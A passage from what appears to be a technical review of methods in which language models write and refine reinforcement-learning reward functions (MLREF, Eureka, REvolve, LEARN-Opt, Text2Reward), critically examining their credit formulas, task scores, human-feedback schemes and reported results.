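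Fitting a generated reward's parameters to rankings slightly predates R\*. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) kept the reward's structure fixed and updated its parameters during training when its ranking of behaviour disagreed with the language model's. This consistently improved the final policies. R\* adds a search over reward structures.

*R\** reports that agents on eight simulated manipulation tasks learned faster and reached higher final success with its rewards than with Eureka's. Its rewards also outperformed the human-written ones. Liu and colleagues discuss R\* in their paper on MLREF but compare MLREF only with Eureka and RF-Agent, so their results don't show whether R\* or MLREF, the two term-level methods, works better.

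### MLREF: a permanent pool of terms

In R\*, every term belongs to a stored reward function. MLREF (Module Level Reward Evolution Framework) instead stores the terms themselves in a "module pool" that persists across rounds. It combines terms from the pool into a temporary reward function to train a policy.

Each term's specification contains a name, the input variables with their types, and a description of what the term should do. In the first round, the language model writes four to six specifications and then the code for each one. It does this three times in parallel, producing three variants of the pool.

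In later rounds, the model starts from the shared pool, studies the latest training results and writes a plan for improving it, again three times over. A plan can use four operations:

- Add a term, with a new specification.
- Delete a term that is redundant or seems to do harm.
- Modify a term's code but keep its specification, for instance to correct its scale.
- Rewrite both the code and the specification, keeping only the name.

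The model gives a reason for each operation and writes the code in a separate step. Terms outside the plan stay unchanged. A script then assembles one reward function from each variant, using at most five terms, and a policy trains on each function.

#### Merging and rollback

After training, the script compares each variant's score with the best score so far and discards any variant that falls short by more than a set margin, listed as 0.1. Suppose the best success rate so far is 0.60 and the three variants reach 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. The script keeps the first two and pools all their terms. If both have a term with the same name, it keeps the better-performing version.

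Under this rule, a deletion only takes effect if every surviving variant made it, because otherwise the merge restores the term from another variant. Modifications may also fail to combine. Suppose the 0.65 variant improved the reach term and the 0.55 variant improved the grip term. Both variants contain a grip term, and if "better-performing" refers to the variant's score, the merge keeps the old grip term from the 0.65 variant. New terms combine more easily because they usually have new names.

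If all three variants fall short, the pool goes back to its previous state, and the failed plan goes into the next prompt so that the model can try something else. Eureka would instead continue from the best of the three failures.

One search takes nine rounds, or 27 training runs. Liu and colleagues run three searches per task, for a total of 81 runs, almost the same as the 80 they gave Eureka and RF-Agent.

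### How MLREF assigns credit

The script selects which reward terms to use and sets the weight of each. It gives every term two credits, one based on the training curves and one on the language model's assessment.

For the first, let $P_t$ be the task score at step $t$ of training and $R_t$ the reward from one term, both smoothed with a 30-step moving average. The raw credit is the highest correlation between them when the score may lag behind the reward by up to 10 steps:

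$$c^{\text{raw}} = \max_{0 \le \ell \le 10} \operatorname{corr}\big(P_{t+\ell},\, R_t\big)$$

A second value, $c^{\text{diff}}$, is the same calculation applied to changes over 30 steps, $P_{t+30} - P_t$ and $R_{t+30} - R_t$. It asks whether the two curves rise at the same time, whereas two curves that both drift upwards can have a high raw correlation without doing so. The correlation credit is the average of the two:

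$$c^{\text{corr}} = 0.5\, c^{\text{raw}} + 0.5\, c^{\text{diff}}$$

For the other credit, $c^{\text{LLM}}$, the language model selects terms and proposes weights, which the script rescales to add up to 1. Terms that the model leaves out get 0. Both credits start at 0 and carry over between rounds, with the new value counting for 70% and the old one for 30%. Writing $\tilde c$ for these running values, the script combines them into

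$$s_i = 0.5\,\frac{\tilde c_i^{\,\text{LLM}}}{\sum_j \tilde c_j^{\,\text{LLM}}} + 0.5\,\frac{e^{\tilde c_i^{\,\text{corr}}/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde c_j^{\,\text{corr}}/0.25}}$$

To choose terms, it adds a bonus for those it has rarely used:

$$s_i + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln(U+1)}}{n_i+1}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has selected term $i$ and $U$ is the total for all terms in the pool. The five highest values get in. The bonus affects only this choice, and each selected term's weight in the reward is $s_i$.

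After 20 selections in total, an unused term gets a bonus of 0.35 and a term with four uses gets 0.07. The values of $s_i$ add up to 1, so they average only 0.14 in a pool of seven terms. The bonus is therefore usually enough to get a new term a trial.

#### A case with two terms

Suppose a cabinet reward has a reach term, which pays for closeness to the handle, and a door term, which pays only when the door is open. One training run produces these values:

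| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reach term | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Door term | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the smoothing, uses changes between neighbouring checkpoints, and allows a lag of 0 or 1. The door term matches the success rate exactly, so its two correlations and its credit are all 1.

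The reach term's raw correlation with the success rate is 0.64 with no lag and 0.86 with a lag of 1, so $c^{\text{raw}}$ is 0.86. But the term improved most before the success rate began to rise, so changes in the two correlate negatively, and $c^{\text{diff}}$ is −0.92. The term's credit is −0.03.

After the 70% update, the running credits are 0.70 for the door term and −0.02 for the reach term. The exponential formula turns these into shares of 0.95 and 0.05. If the language model proposed weights of 0.4 for the door term and 0.6 for the reach term, the correlation-based shares change them to 0.67 and 0.33, so the door term now has the larger weight.

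This is probably the wrong lesson to draw from the run. The door term gives no reward until the arm has opened the door, so it can't have helped the arm open it the first time. Its perfect correlation follows from its definition. If a light inside the cabinet came on whenever the door opened, a term that rewarded turning on the light would have the same correlation.

The allowance for lag is meant to help terms that improve success only later, but it covers just 10 steps, and training during the search lasts 3,000 epochs. If the log has one entry per epoch, the allowance barely helps a term that brings the gripper to the handle hundreds of epochs before the first success. A term's value can also stay flat while that term provides all of the useful training signal, as the rotation term's did in Eureka's Shadow Hand log.

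The language model's half of the credit could correct such errors, but the model's prompt recommends terms whose values changed a lot during training, so it tends to favour the same kind of term. Correlation also does not depend on scale, so multiplying a term by 100 leaves its credit unchanged but makes it count 100 times as much in the sum. MLREF relies on the model to detect this and modify the code.

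MLREF directly tests a reward term only when it happens to train a variant without that term, and such a variant usually differs in other ways too.

### Results on 17 tasks

Liu and colleagues tested MLREF on seven Isaac Gym tasks and ten two-handed manipulation tasks. They group the Isaac Gym tasks as locomotion, although three involve hands or an arm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rewards for all three methods. They then trained five new policies with each final reward for 20,000 epochs. The middle row below is calculated from the published task scores, using the reference values from Gao and colleagues that the paper also uses.

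| Average | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Isaac Gym tasks, human-normalised | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| The same without the cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Ten two-handed tasks, success rate | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

MLREF's headline gain of 25.2% on the first group comes entirely from the cabinet task. MLREF solved that task almost perfectly, with a success rate of 0.997 against 0.701 for RF-Agent and 0.397 for Eureka. But because the cabinet's normalised score has a tiny denominator, this result counts as 13.7 times the human gain. Eureka has the highest average on the other six tasks. MLREF had the best mean on four of the seven tasks, though on Ant its lead was only 12.47 to 12.35.

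On the two-handed tasks, MLREF had the highest average but was best on only two of the ten. Eureka was best on five and RF-Agent on three. MLREF's average was high largely because it avoided bad failures. On the task of lifting a pot with two hands, MLREF succeeded 93% of the time with little variation between training runs, while Eureka averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 47 points. That spread suggests that some of Eureka's runs worked and others failed almost completely.

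Liu and colleagues also argue that rollback makes the search more stable, pointing to Shadow Hand and Catch Abreast, a two-handed catching task. On both, MLREF's scores were steadier than the other methods', which varied widely between rounds. Eureka's score on Catch Abreast fell sharply after a strong first round. But Eureka had better final results on both tasks, scoring 17.1 against MLREF's 11.8 on Shadow Hand and 0.72 against 0.64 on Catch Abreast. Eureka returns the best candidate from any round, so a later collapse wastes training but doesn't lower the final result.

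MLREF's Shadow Hand result had a standard deviation of 9.7, so the chosen reward was unreliable even though the search looked steady. On this task, MLREF's credit formula would handle a flat but useful rotation term poorly. That might partly explain the unreliability, but the published results don't include the credits needed to check.

#### Removing the pool or the credit formula

The ablations cover three tasks:

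| Version | Ant | Block Stack | Bottle Cap | Average share of full performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MLREF | 12.47 ± 0.30 | 0.313 ± 0.244 | 0.987 ± 0.012 | 100% |
| No pool | 11.51 ± 0.64 | 0.085 ± 0.040 | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 73.2% |
| No weight optimisation | 11.68 ± 1.14 | 0.044 ± 0.025 | 0.829 ± 0.338 | 63.9% |

Without the pool, the language model writes a complete reward function in each round, as in Eureka. Most of the drop to 73.2% comes from Block Stack, where even the full method succeeds less than a third of the time and its results vary widely. With five training runs per version, the difference on Block Stack is about two standard errors. On the other two tasks, the version without a pool keeps 96% of the full method's performance. So the pool probably helps, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on one difficult task.

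Without weight optimisation, the language model chooses both the terms and their weights by itself. Performance then falls on all three tasks, to 89% of the full method's level even excluding Block Stack. This supports the general view that language models are poor at setting numbers. It is weaker evidence for the correlation formula, because the ablation also removes the averaging over rounds and the bonus for rarely used terms, and any of the three changes could explain the drop. Liu and colleagues add that the ablated versions often chose rewards that scored well during the search but did worse in the longer final training.

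Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut performance to 40.9%, a bigger loss than removing either the pool or the weight optimisation. Removing the written reflection on training results also lowered performance more than removing either of them.

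## The task score that steers the search

Eureka needs no human help between the first prompt and the final reward function, but only because someone has already written the task score $F$. Without it, the program would finish the first round with up to 16 trained policies and no way to choose between them. Ma and colleagues took their scores from the benchmarks, whose designers had written them along with the human rewards. Most are short:

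- **Opening a cabinet:** 1 if the drawer's position is above 0.39, and 0 otherwise.
- **Running:** the forward distance covered per step.
- **Moving an object with two hands:** 1 if the object is within 0.03 of its target, and 0 otherwise.

Writing even a short task score can require knowledge of the simulator. In NVIDIA's newer version of Eureka, the score for running is one line of code, but it uses an internal variable that isn't in the observation code Eureka gives the language model. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes replacing that line with average forward speed, which meant calling a helper function that depends on several more internal variables.

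The task score $F$ has three uses in Eureka. It ranks the candidates, so it determines which reward the model rewrites and which one the search returns. Its values also appear in the written feedback, with an instruction to the model to start again if they stay near zero. Finally, Ma and colleagues used it to compare Eureka's rewards with the human ones, taking the highest $F$ among ten saved versions of the policy from each training run and averaging over five runs.

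Because the same number is used for all three purposes, the search can't expose a mistake in it. For example, the cabinet score doesn't measure how the drawer opens. If one reward produced an arm that wrenched the drawer open by its edge slightly more reliably than the others opened it, the search would rank that reward first, report success to the model and then record a win over the human reward. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks have no $F$.

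### Could whoever wrote the score have written the reward?

Hazra and colleagues call the need for a task score a chicken-and-egg problem. They say that someone who can design a good task score could arguably design a good reward function just as easily, and so wouldn't need the search.

The natural reply is that success is often easier to check than to teach. The score judges finished attempts, and it only has to be right about the policies that the search produces. A reward function has to say something useful about every step of a clumsy early attempt, and it has to hold up while training looks for any behaviour that makes it larger. (The search puts some pressure on $F$ too, because it keeps the highest scorer out of 80, so a policy can still win by exploiting a flawed score.)

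A score can therefore be all-or-nothing in a way that a reward can't. Hazra and colleagues score a running humanoid by its average forward speed if it stays upright for all 1,000 steps, and give it 0 if it falls at any point. This is a sensible way to judge a runner, but as a reward it would be 0 until the humanoid could already stay upright for the whole episode.

The REvolve experiments included hand-written scores and expert rewards for the same tasks, which makes it possible to test the argument. In one task, a robot hand with 30 controls has to turn a latch and open a door. If it succeeds after $n$ steps, where $n$ is between 50 and 400, the score is

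$$F = 1 - \frac{n - 50}{700}$$

so the fastest policies get 1, the slowest successful ones get 0.5, and those that never open the door get 0. The expert reward has terms for the distance from palm to handle, the angle of the hinge and the speed of the joints, plus bonuses of 2, 8 and 10 as the door passes three angles. It contains ten hand-picked constants. The score needs little more than a definition of "open" and a step counter, so the reply holds well here.

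In the driving task, by contrast, the score gives −1 for a collision and otherwise averages a mark for speed and a mark for position. A car gets full marks if it travels at 8 to 11.5 metres per second and is within half a metre of its route. The expert reward also has speed and position terms, along with terms for the gap to obstacles ahead and for smooth steering. The score has about ten constants of its own, so whoever wrote it had already done much of the work of writing a reward. It doesn't measure smoothness, although the task description given to GPT-4 asks for smooth driving.

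Still, "just as easily" is an exaggeration, even for driving. Hazra and colleagues knew the score exactly and had four expert terms that measured much the same things, but they still had to search for weights that worked by training policies and comparing their scores. The 17 weight settings they published scored between 0.256 and 0.653.

The running tasks are stronger evidence against the objection. Their score, forward distance per step, is about as easy to write as a score can be, and an agent can train on it directly because it gives a number at every step. Yet in the earlier table of normalised scores, the four-legged Ant robot barely moved when trained on this score but ran well when trained on the human reward.

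The running score measures only speed, so Eureka's duck-walking and hopping humanoids could do well on it. The objection therefore holds in a narrower form, because some score is often easy to write, but a good score for gait or driving may be as hard to write as a good reward. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, which uses the task score throughout training to decide which candidates to train longer. They call this dependence a key limitation and give the example of a four-legged robot that should walk with a "nice" gait.

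Scores that are easy to write can also fail to distinguish between failed attempts. The door score gives 0 both to a hand that never touches the door and to one that turns the latch but doesn't pull. If every candidate in a round fails, the ranking is arbitrary, and the search may rewrite the worst of them. Partial credit for reaching the handle and turning the latch would help, but someone would have to decide how much each stage is worth, which is the reward-shaping problem again.

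REvolve's main version uses human ratings instead of a written score inside the loop. Those ratings only compare policies that people have judged against each other, so Hazra and colleagues returned to the hand-written scores for their main comparison with Eureka.

### A search with an answer key

Mathematics problems are easy to score because an answer key shows whether a solution is right. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, used such a score to search for reward functions for training a language model. The policy is a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and an episode is one written solution to a school-level word problem from the GSM8K collection.

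A larger model, Kimi K2, wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds. Each candidate was added to three fixed rewards, two for putting the working and the answer in the right tags and one for a correct answer. The small model then trained for 500 steps and attempted all 1,319 test questions. The next prompt listed the earlier rewards with their scores. The search took about 40 hours on one GPU.

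The results also count against the chicken-and-egg objection, because knowing how to mark the answers was not enough to know which reward would help. One of the fixed rewards already gives points for correct answers, so it contains most of what the score measures. With only the fixed rewards, the trained model answered 43.8% of the test questions correctly. Adding the best discovered reward raised this to 64.9%. That reward ignores the answer, counts the non-empty lines of working, and gives 3 points for three or more.

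A dependable score also helps identify reward functions that seem reasonable but work badly. One candidate deducted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the working, to stop the model from copying it. The model learned to avoid the right number while it reasoned, then guessed, and got 5.5% of the questions right. Another candidate gave a large bonus for correct answers with very short working. The model stopped showing its working before it had learned to solve anything, and its accuracy fell to 3%.

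#### What the ranking measures

Ahmadi and colleagues ranked candidates by F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. They chose it to balance correct answers against correct formatting, but with their definitions it doesn't do that. Let $C$ be the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong answers and $M$ the number of solutions with no readable answer. Precision is $C/(C+W)$ and recall is $C/(C+M)$, which gives

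$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + W + M}$$

Every question falls into one of the three groups, so $C + W + M$ is the total number of questions. Dividing through by that total and writing $a$ for accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1 + a}$$

F1 rises whenever accuracy $a$ rises, so both produce the same ranking. For the paper's best combination of rewards, an accuracy of 0.660 gives an F1 of 0.795, which matches the reported value. A wrong answer and a badly formatted one lower the score by the same amount.

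Formatting still affects the ranking, because a correct answer outside the expected tags counts as a failure. Ahmadi and colleagues also trained the model on combinations of the discovered rewards. Their best combination, with five discovered rewards, reached 66.0%, and one with three reached 58.5%. When they accepted a correct number anywhere in the output, the five-reward combination scored 67.3% and the three-reward one 67.7%, so the whole original gap came from where the model put its answers. They don't report this more lenient score for the fixed rewards alone, and better formatting could also account for some of the 21-point gain.

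The study used the same 1,319 test questions to rank the candidates, supply the scores in the prompts and produce the final results. Some rewards will have ranked highest partly because they happened to suit these questions, so the winners' scores are probably a little too high. This can't explain most of the gain, since the standard error of one accuracy figure is only about 1.3 percentage points. But the four best single rewards are within about 1.1 points of each other, so their order means little. Setting aside some of the 7,473 training questions for the ranking would have easily avoided this bias.

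As a control, Ahmadi and colleagues combined five rewards drawn at random from the 50, and accuracy fell to 2.4%. They conclude that ranked feedback drives the improvement. But the draw included the reward for very short working, which ruins training by itself. A random five would include at least one of the three worst rewards only about 28% of the time. The control shows that someone has to filter the rewards before combining them, and the score makes that possible. It provides little evidence about whether showing the scores to Kimi K2 improved its later rewards.

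### Asking the model to write the score

LEARN-Opt, the method that *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* introduced in November 2025, has the language model write $F$ as well as the reward. A user supplies a sentence stating the task and a description of the system in ordinary language, which lists what each observation and action means. Three modules do the rest:

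- **Generation.** One prompt extracts a list of the observations and actions. Another uses it to write a batch of reward functions, and a script tests the code and returns any errors for repair.
- **Execution.** A policy trains on each reward. The module then runs the policy and records its behaviour in a table, with a named column for every observation and action.
- **Evaluation.** The model writes programs that read these tables and choose the best candidate.

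The evaluation module is the new part. Given a "planner" prompt, the model reasons about what good behaviour would look like in the task and proposes a measurement. It then receives a "coder" prompt and turns the proposal into an analyser, which consists of two functions, one that computes the measurement and one that ranks the candidates by it. The module builds three analysers this way, and each votes for one candidate.

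For a running robot, one analyser might measure average forward speed and another the total distance covered, while a third mistakenly measures speed in any direction. The third would vote for a robot that runs sideways, but the other two would probably outvote it. The analysers are built once, during the first batch. In later rounds they run on the new tables, and the winner's code and measurements go back to the model, which rewrites the code.

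#### Comparison with Eureka

The experiments covered five tasks in Isaac Lab, mostly with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. Each method ran ten complete searches per task with eight candidates per round. Eureka used hand-written scores to guide its search, and the same scores were later used to evaluate both methods. A third version replaced LEARN-Opt's derived scores with the hand-written ones during the search, which helps isolate the effect of the derived scores.

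The table gives the average over the ten searches, after training the final rewards again with four new random seeds:

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt, hand-written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
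| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

On average, LEARN-Opt did worse than Eureka on three tasks and better on two, and neither matched the simulator's default reward on any of them. The paper emphasizes the best of the ten searches because results varied widely between searches. When the best searches are compared, LEARN-Opt beat Eureka on Cartpole, Ant and the cabinet, and Eureka was slightly ahead on the other two.

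On the cabinet task, LEARN-Opt's best reward scored 0.52 and Eureka's scored 0.26. The derived score can't be the reason for this gap, because LEARN-Opt did about equally well on the task with the hand-written score. The paper attributes Eureka's failure to a mismatch between the task sentence and the source code in its prompt. LEARN-Opt's written description of the system probably explains its better result.

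The last two columns are the better test of the derived scores. On Ant, switching to the hand-written score raised the average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation between searches from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter also improved. The humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and Cartpole got worse, though with a very wide spread. The clearest loss from using the derived score came on Ant, which is a little surprising because the task is to run forward as fast as possible and the right measurement seems obvious.

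LEARN-Opt failed most clearly on the humanoid, where its best reward scored 5.42, below the default reward's 5.79. Of the models tried later, only the pairing of GPT-4.1 nano for the rewards and the larger GPT-4.1 mini for the evaluation found a reward that beat the default.

Its rewards also tended to work better with the random seed used during the search. The best cabinet reward kept the drawer open for 82% of steps with that seed and 52% with new ones. This drop matters to someone who wants to reuse the reward function, but a user who only wants one good policy can keep the one trained with the original seed.

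#### The human input that remains

Someone still has to write the system description, and a good description can contain most of the score. In Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the description states that the pole is upright when its angle is zero, and the hand-written score is the average squared angle. For the quadcopter, the list of observations includes the distance to the desired position along each axis, and the score is the straight-line distance to that position. The model still had to choose these quantities and write the code, but it didn't have to work out what success meant from scratch. The descriptions also drew partly on the simulator's source code, which LEARN-Opt is supposed to do without.

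The experimenters also reintroduced hand-written scores to choose the number of analysers. They took 150 sets of trained candidates from Ant, the humanoid and the cabinet, and checked how often the vote agreed with the hand-written score. Agreement improved up to three analysers and fell when each analyser used more than one measurement, so they chose three analysers with one measurement each. This is a reasonable way to set up the method, but the three tasks used to choose the settings were also among the five test tasks.

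Relying on the best of ten searches is more of a problem, because the experiments used the hand-written score to choose the best of the ten final rewards. A user without such a score would need another way to find the good one among ten rewards, most of them probably worse than what a competent human would write. The analysers might be able to do this, but the experiments didn't test it.

If a derived score is wrong, the search will optimise for the wrong goal without any visible error. The analysers don't change after the first batch, so a bad measurement affects every later round. Voting protects against some mistakes. If each analyser picked the right candidate 80% of the time and their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be right about 90% of the time. But the same model writes all three from the same description. If the description is ambiguous, the model may well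 misread it the same way each time, and the vote would then be no better than a single analyser.

### Distance from an expert

People can sometimes demonstrate a task that they can't define. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) ran a search whose score measures how closely a policy's behaviour resembles recorded demonstrations.

Chirra and colleagues searched for a formula more general than a reward for one task. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. For each state and action, it estimates a number $x$, which is positive if that pair is more common in the expert's behaviour and negative if it is more common in the agent's. A formula then turns $x$ into a reward. Researchers had derived several such formulas from theory, and Chirra and colleagues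 used GPT-4.1 mini to combine and modify them. They tested 200 candidates in three hours on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders.

#### The Wasserstein distance

The score for each candidate was the Wasserstein distance between the trained policy's behaviour and the expert's. A common way to explain this distance is with piles of sand. Each state and action that the policy visits is a point with a little sand on it, and so is each one that the expert visits. The distance is the least work it takes to move the policy's sand until it matches the expert's, where work means the amount of sand times how far it travels:

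$$W = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the policy's points, $y_j$ is one of the expert's, $d$ is the distance between them, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of the sand that moves from $x_i$ to $y_j$. The minimum is over all plans that use up the policy's sand and fill the expert's pile exactly.

Suppose an expert's hand passes through positions 0, 10 and 20 cm, and policy A's passes through 2, 12 and 22 cm. The shortest way to match the expert's positions is to move each of A's by 2 cm, so the Wasserstein distance is 2 cm. Policy B passes through 0, 10 and 50 cm. Only its last position has to move, but it has to move 30 cm, which averages to a distance of 10 cm over the three positions. A score that counted exact matches would rank B above A, because B has two and A has none. The Wasserstein distance ranks A higher because it depends on how close the positions are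 to the expert's. It can therefore rank policies that all fail, which an all-or-nothing score can't do.

#### The formula and its results

The winning formula was

$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(x)\,\big[\tanh(x) + 1\big]$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Since $\tfrac{1}{2}[\tanh(x)+1]$ equals $\sigma(2x)$, the formula is simply $\sigma(x)\,\sigma(2x)$. It pays 0.25 at $x = 0$ and only 0.002 at $x = -2$, a value that Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour. The formula in GAIL, a standard method, pays 0.69 and 0.13 at the same points, so an agent trained with GAIL still earns a fair amount for behaving almost randomly.

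On Space Invaders, the new formula reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL, the best of the existing formulas, and raised the game score by 12.5%. It also did better on games not used in the search. On a set of simulated robots, its advantage was smaller, and its median score was slightly below that of another existing formula. Its gains over GAIL depended on how the discriminator was regularised (kept from fitting its data too closely), and it was ahead in three of five settings.

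#### Where the demonstrations come from

The human input is ten demonstrations for each task. In these experiments, they came from agents trained on each task's own reward, and Chirra and colleagues kept only successful attempts, so someone had already written a reward for every task. Outside a benchmark, a person would usually have to provide the demonstrations. That is easy enough for driving, because people can demonstrate good driving even if they struggle to define it in a formula. It is much harder for a four-legged robot's gait, because people can't perform the gait themselves.

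The distance $d$ also depends on how errors in different units are weighted. If a robot's state includes positions in metres and joint angles in radians, someone has to decide how many radians count as much as a metre. With a poor choice, a large error in the grip might affect the score less than a trivial one in the elbow. Choosing this weight is easier than designing a whole reward, but it requires the same kind of guess.

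A small distance doesn't guarantee success either. Policy A stays within 2 cm of the expert throughout, but if the handle is 1 cm wide, it may miss every time. The score can also penalise improvement, because the Wasserstein distance counts every departure from the expert as an error. On one of the games, some trained agents outscored the expert they were imitating. On Space Invaders, Chirra and colleagues could use the game's own score to check that imitation and performance had improved together. A team with only demonstrations would have to watch the policy to check this.

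## Human judgement in place of a task score

People can often recognise good running or driving even when they can't write a score for it. A person can watch videos of the trained policies and then rank them in place of the task score $F$, give the language model feedback in place of the training statistics, or do both.

### Text2Reward

In Text2Reward (Xie et al., 2023), GPT-4 writes one reward function at a time, so people only give advice and do not rank candidates.

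GPT-4 receives a compact description of the environment instead of the simulator's source code. An expert first writes this description as Python classes, which name the robot, the objects and their properties and give the type of each variable. The prompt also lists helper functions, such as one for distances between points. One version of the method searches a library of tested rewards for the task whose instruction is most similar to the new one and adds that task's reward to the prompt as an example.

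The system then runs the generated code and sends any error message back to GPT-4 for repair until the code works. Xie and colleagues report that this cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. The initial error rate evidently depends on the set-up, since it was far higher in the CARD paper's test.

Without human comments, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, even though Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning algorithm to suit the expert rewards. They also invented six movement tasks, such as a backflip for a one-legged robot, for which no expert reward existed. They watched 100 attempts at each of these tasks and agreed on which ones succeeded. The success rates were 94% to 100%, but the judges had also designed the method.

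After training, a user watches a video of the policy, looks at its learning curve and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt. The user doesn't see the code. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments in their experiments themselves, though they present the method as a way for people without programming skills to take part.

They tried it on two tasks. In Ant Lie Down, a four-legged robot had to lie down, and the first policy made it do so the wrong way up. The comment was that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and the next policy corrected this. In the main tests, the judges had counted 98% of attempts at this task as successes. Better statistics would not have helped, because the instruction didn't specify which way up the robot should be.

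In Stack Cube, the arm has to pick up a cube, place it on another and let go without disturbing it. With the first drafts of the reward, the arm could not do this reliably. When the prompt had included an example reward, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Without the example, the drafts were worse and the comments helped less.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the first draft. On similar tasks, they found that rewards written with an example used conditions to separate the stages of approaching, grasping and lifting, while rewards written without one added all the stages together. A comment such as "it never lets go of the cube" is probably easier to act on when the code has a separate stage for letting go. The experiment covered only three drafts of each kind, so it is weak evidence about how often comments can fix a poor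 reward.

### Written comments in Eureka

Ma and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on the running humanoid. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and a person's comment replaced the statistics. The search used five rewards and four comments.

The first policy moved in squat jumps, and the human evaluator asked for running instead. GPT-4 added a reward for alternating the legs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground and a reward for an upright torso. The next policy alternated its legs but walked like a duck, with its torso very low. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso and added a penalty for a low one. The humanoid then hopped on one foot. GPT-4 added penalties for fast rotation and for using the legs unequally, but dropped the penalty for a low torso. In the last comment, the evaluator asked GPT-4 to restore that penalty.

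Ma and colleagues wanted the comments to require no expertise, but only someone who had read the code could have written the last one. A person watching the video might have noticed the torso sinking again, though not until after another training run.

Comments also don't show whether each term works. According to the environment code printed in the paper, the penalty for having both feet off the ground uses the forces on two joints instead of the foot sensors. The term for alternating legs compares the first two entries in an unlabelled list of joint angles, so GPT-4 had to guess which joints they were. The legs did alternate in the next video, but not necessarily because of that term. The usual statistics might have exposed the faulty penalty by showing that its value stayed constant.

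Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had not worked on the research two videos in random order, one of the policy trained with comments and one of the policy from the best ordinary Eureka reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. The result is impressive because the search with comments trained five candidates, while the ordinary search trained up to 400. However, the vote compares only two policies, so it doesn't show how often a handful of comments would lead to a gait that people prefer.

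### Ratings from pairs of videos

REvolve uses people both to compare policies and to give feedback on them. Hazra and colleagues showed raters two clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long and from a different policy. Raters chose the better clip or called a tie, then ticked boxes for aspects that were satisfactory or needed improvement. A template turned the ticked boxes into text for GPT-4.

In one driving example, the raters approved of the car's speed, lane keeping and collision avoidance but marked its steering as not smooth. The reward already had a smoothness term,

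$$e^{-\tau (s/0.1)}$$

where $s$ measures how much the last few steering actions varied and $\tau$ is a constant. GPT-4 changed it to

$$e^{-\tau (s/0.1)^2}$$

Small corrections ($s$ below 0.1) now lower the reward less than before, and larger swings lower it more. This matches GPT-4's stated aim, and GPT-4 knew from the comment which term to edit.

#### The Elo formula

To turn the choices into scores, REvolve uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings $S_A$ and $S_B$, the expected result for A is

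$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

which is A's predicted chance of winning if there are no ties. After the comparison, A's rating changes by

$$32\,(f - E_A)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

In the final comparison on the humanoid task, REvolve's policy was rated 1586. Eureka's was rated 1557 when its search used human feedback and 1434 when it used automatic feedback. The formula predicts that REvolve's policy would beat these two with probabilities of

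$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-29/400}} \approx 0.54 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-152/400}} \approx 0.71$$

The 54% is a very narrow lead. If one more rater had preferred Eureka's policy, the two ratings would have moved by 17 points each and swapped places. Distinguishing a true 54% from an even contest by two standard errors would take nearly 600 direct comparisons, but only about 20 for a true 71%. Elo ratings are therefore good for ruling out poor candidates but much less reliable for choosing between the best ones.

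The ratings also have no fixed scale. In each comparison, one policy gains the points the other loses, so the average stays at 1500 even if the policies improve. If raters compared policies only within a round, the best of a poor first round could get the same rating as the best of a good seventh round. Hazra and colleagues therefore also paired new policies with older ones and updated all the ratings after each round.

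### Human against automatic feedback

Hazra and colleagues ran both REvolve and Eureka with human feedback and with automatic feedback. A new group of raters then compared the best policies from each search:

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Door-opening hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
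| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
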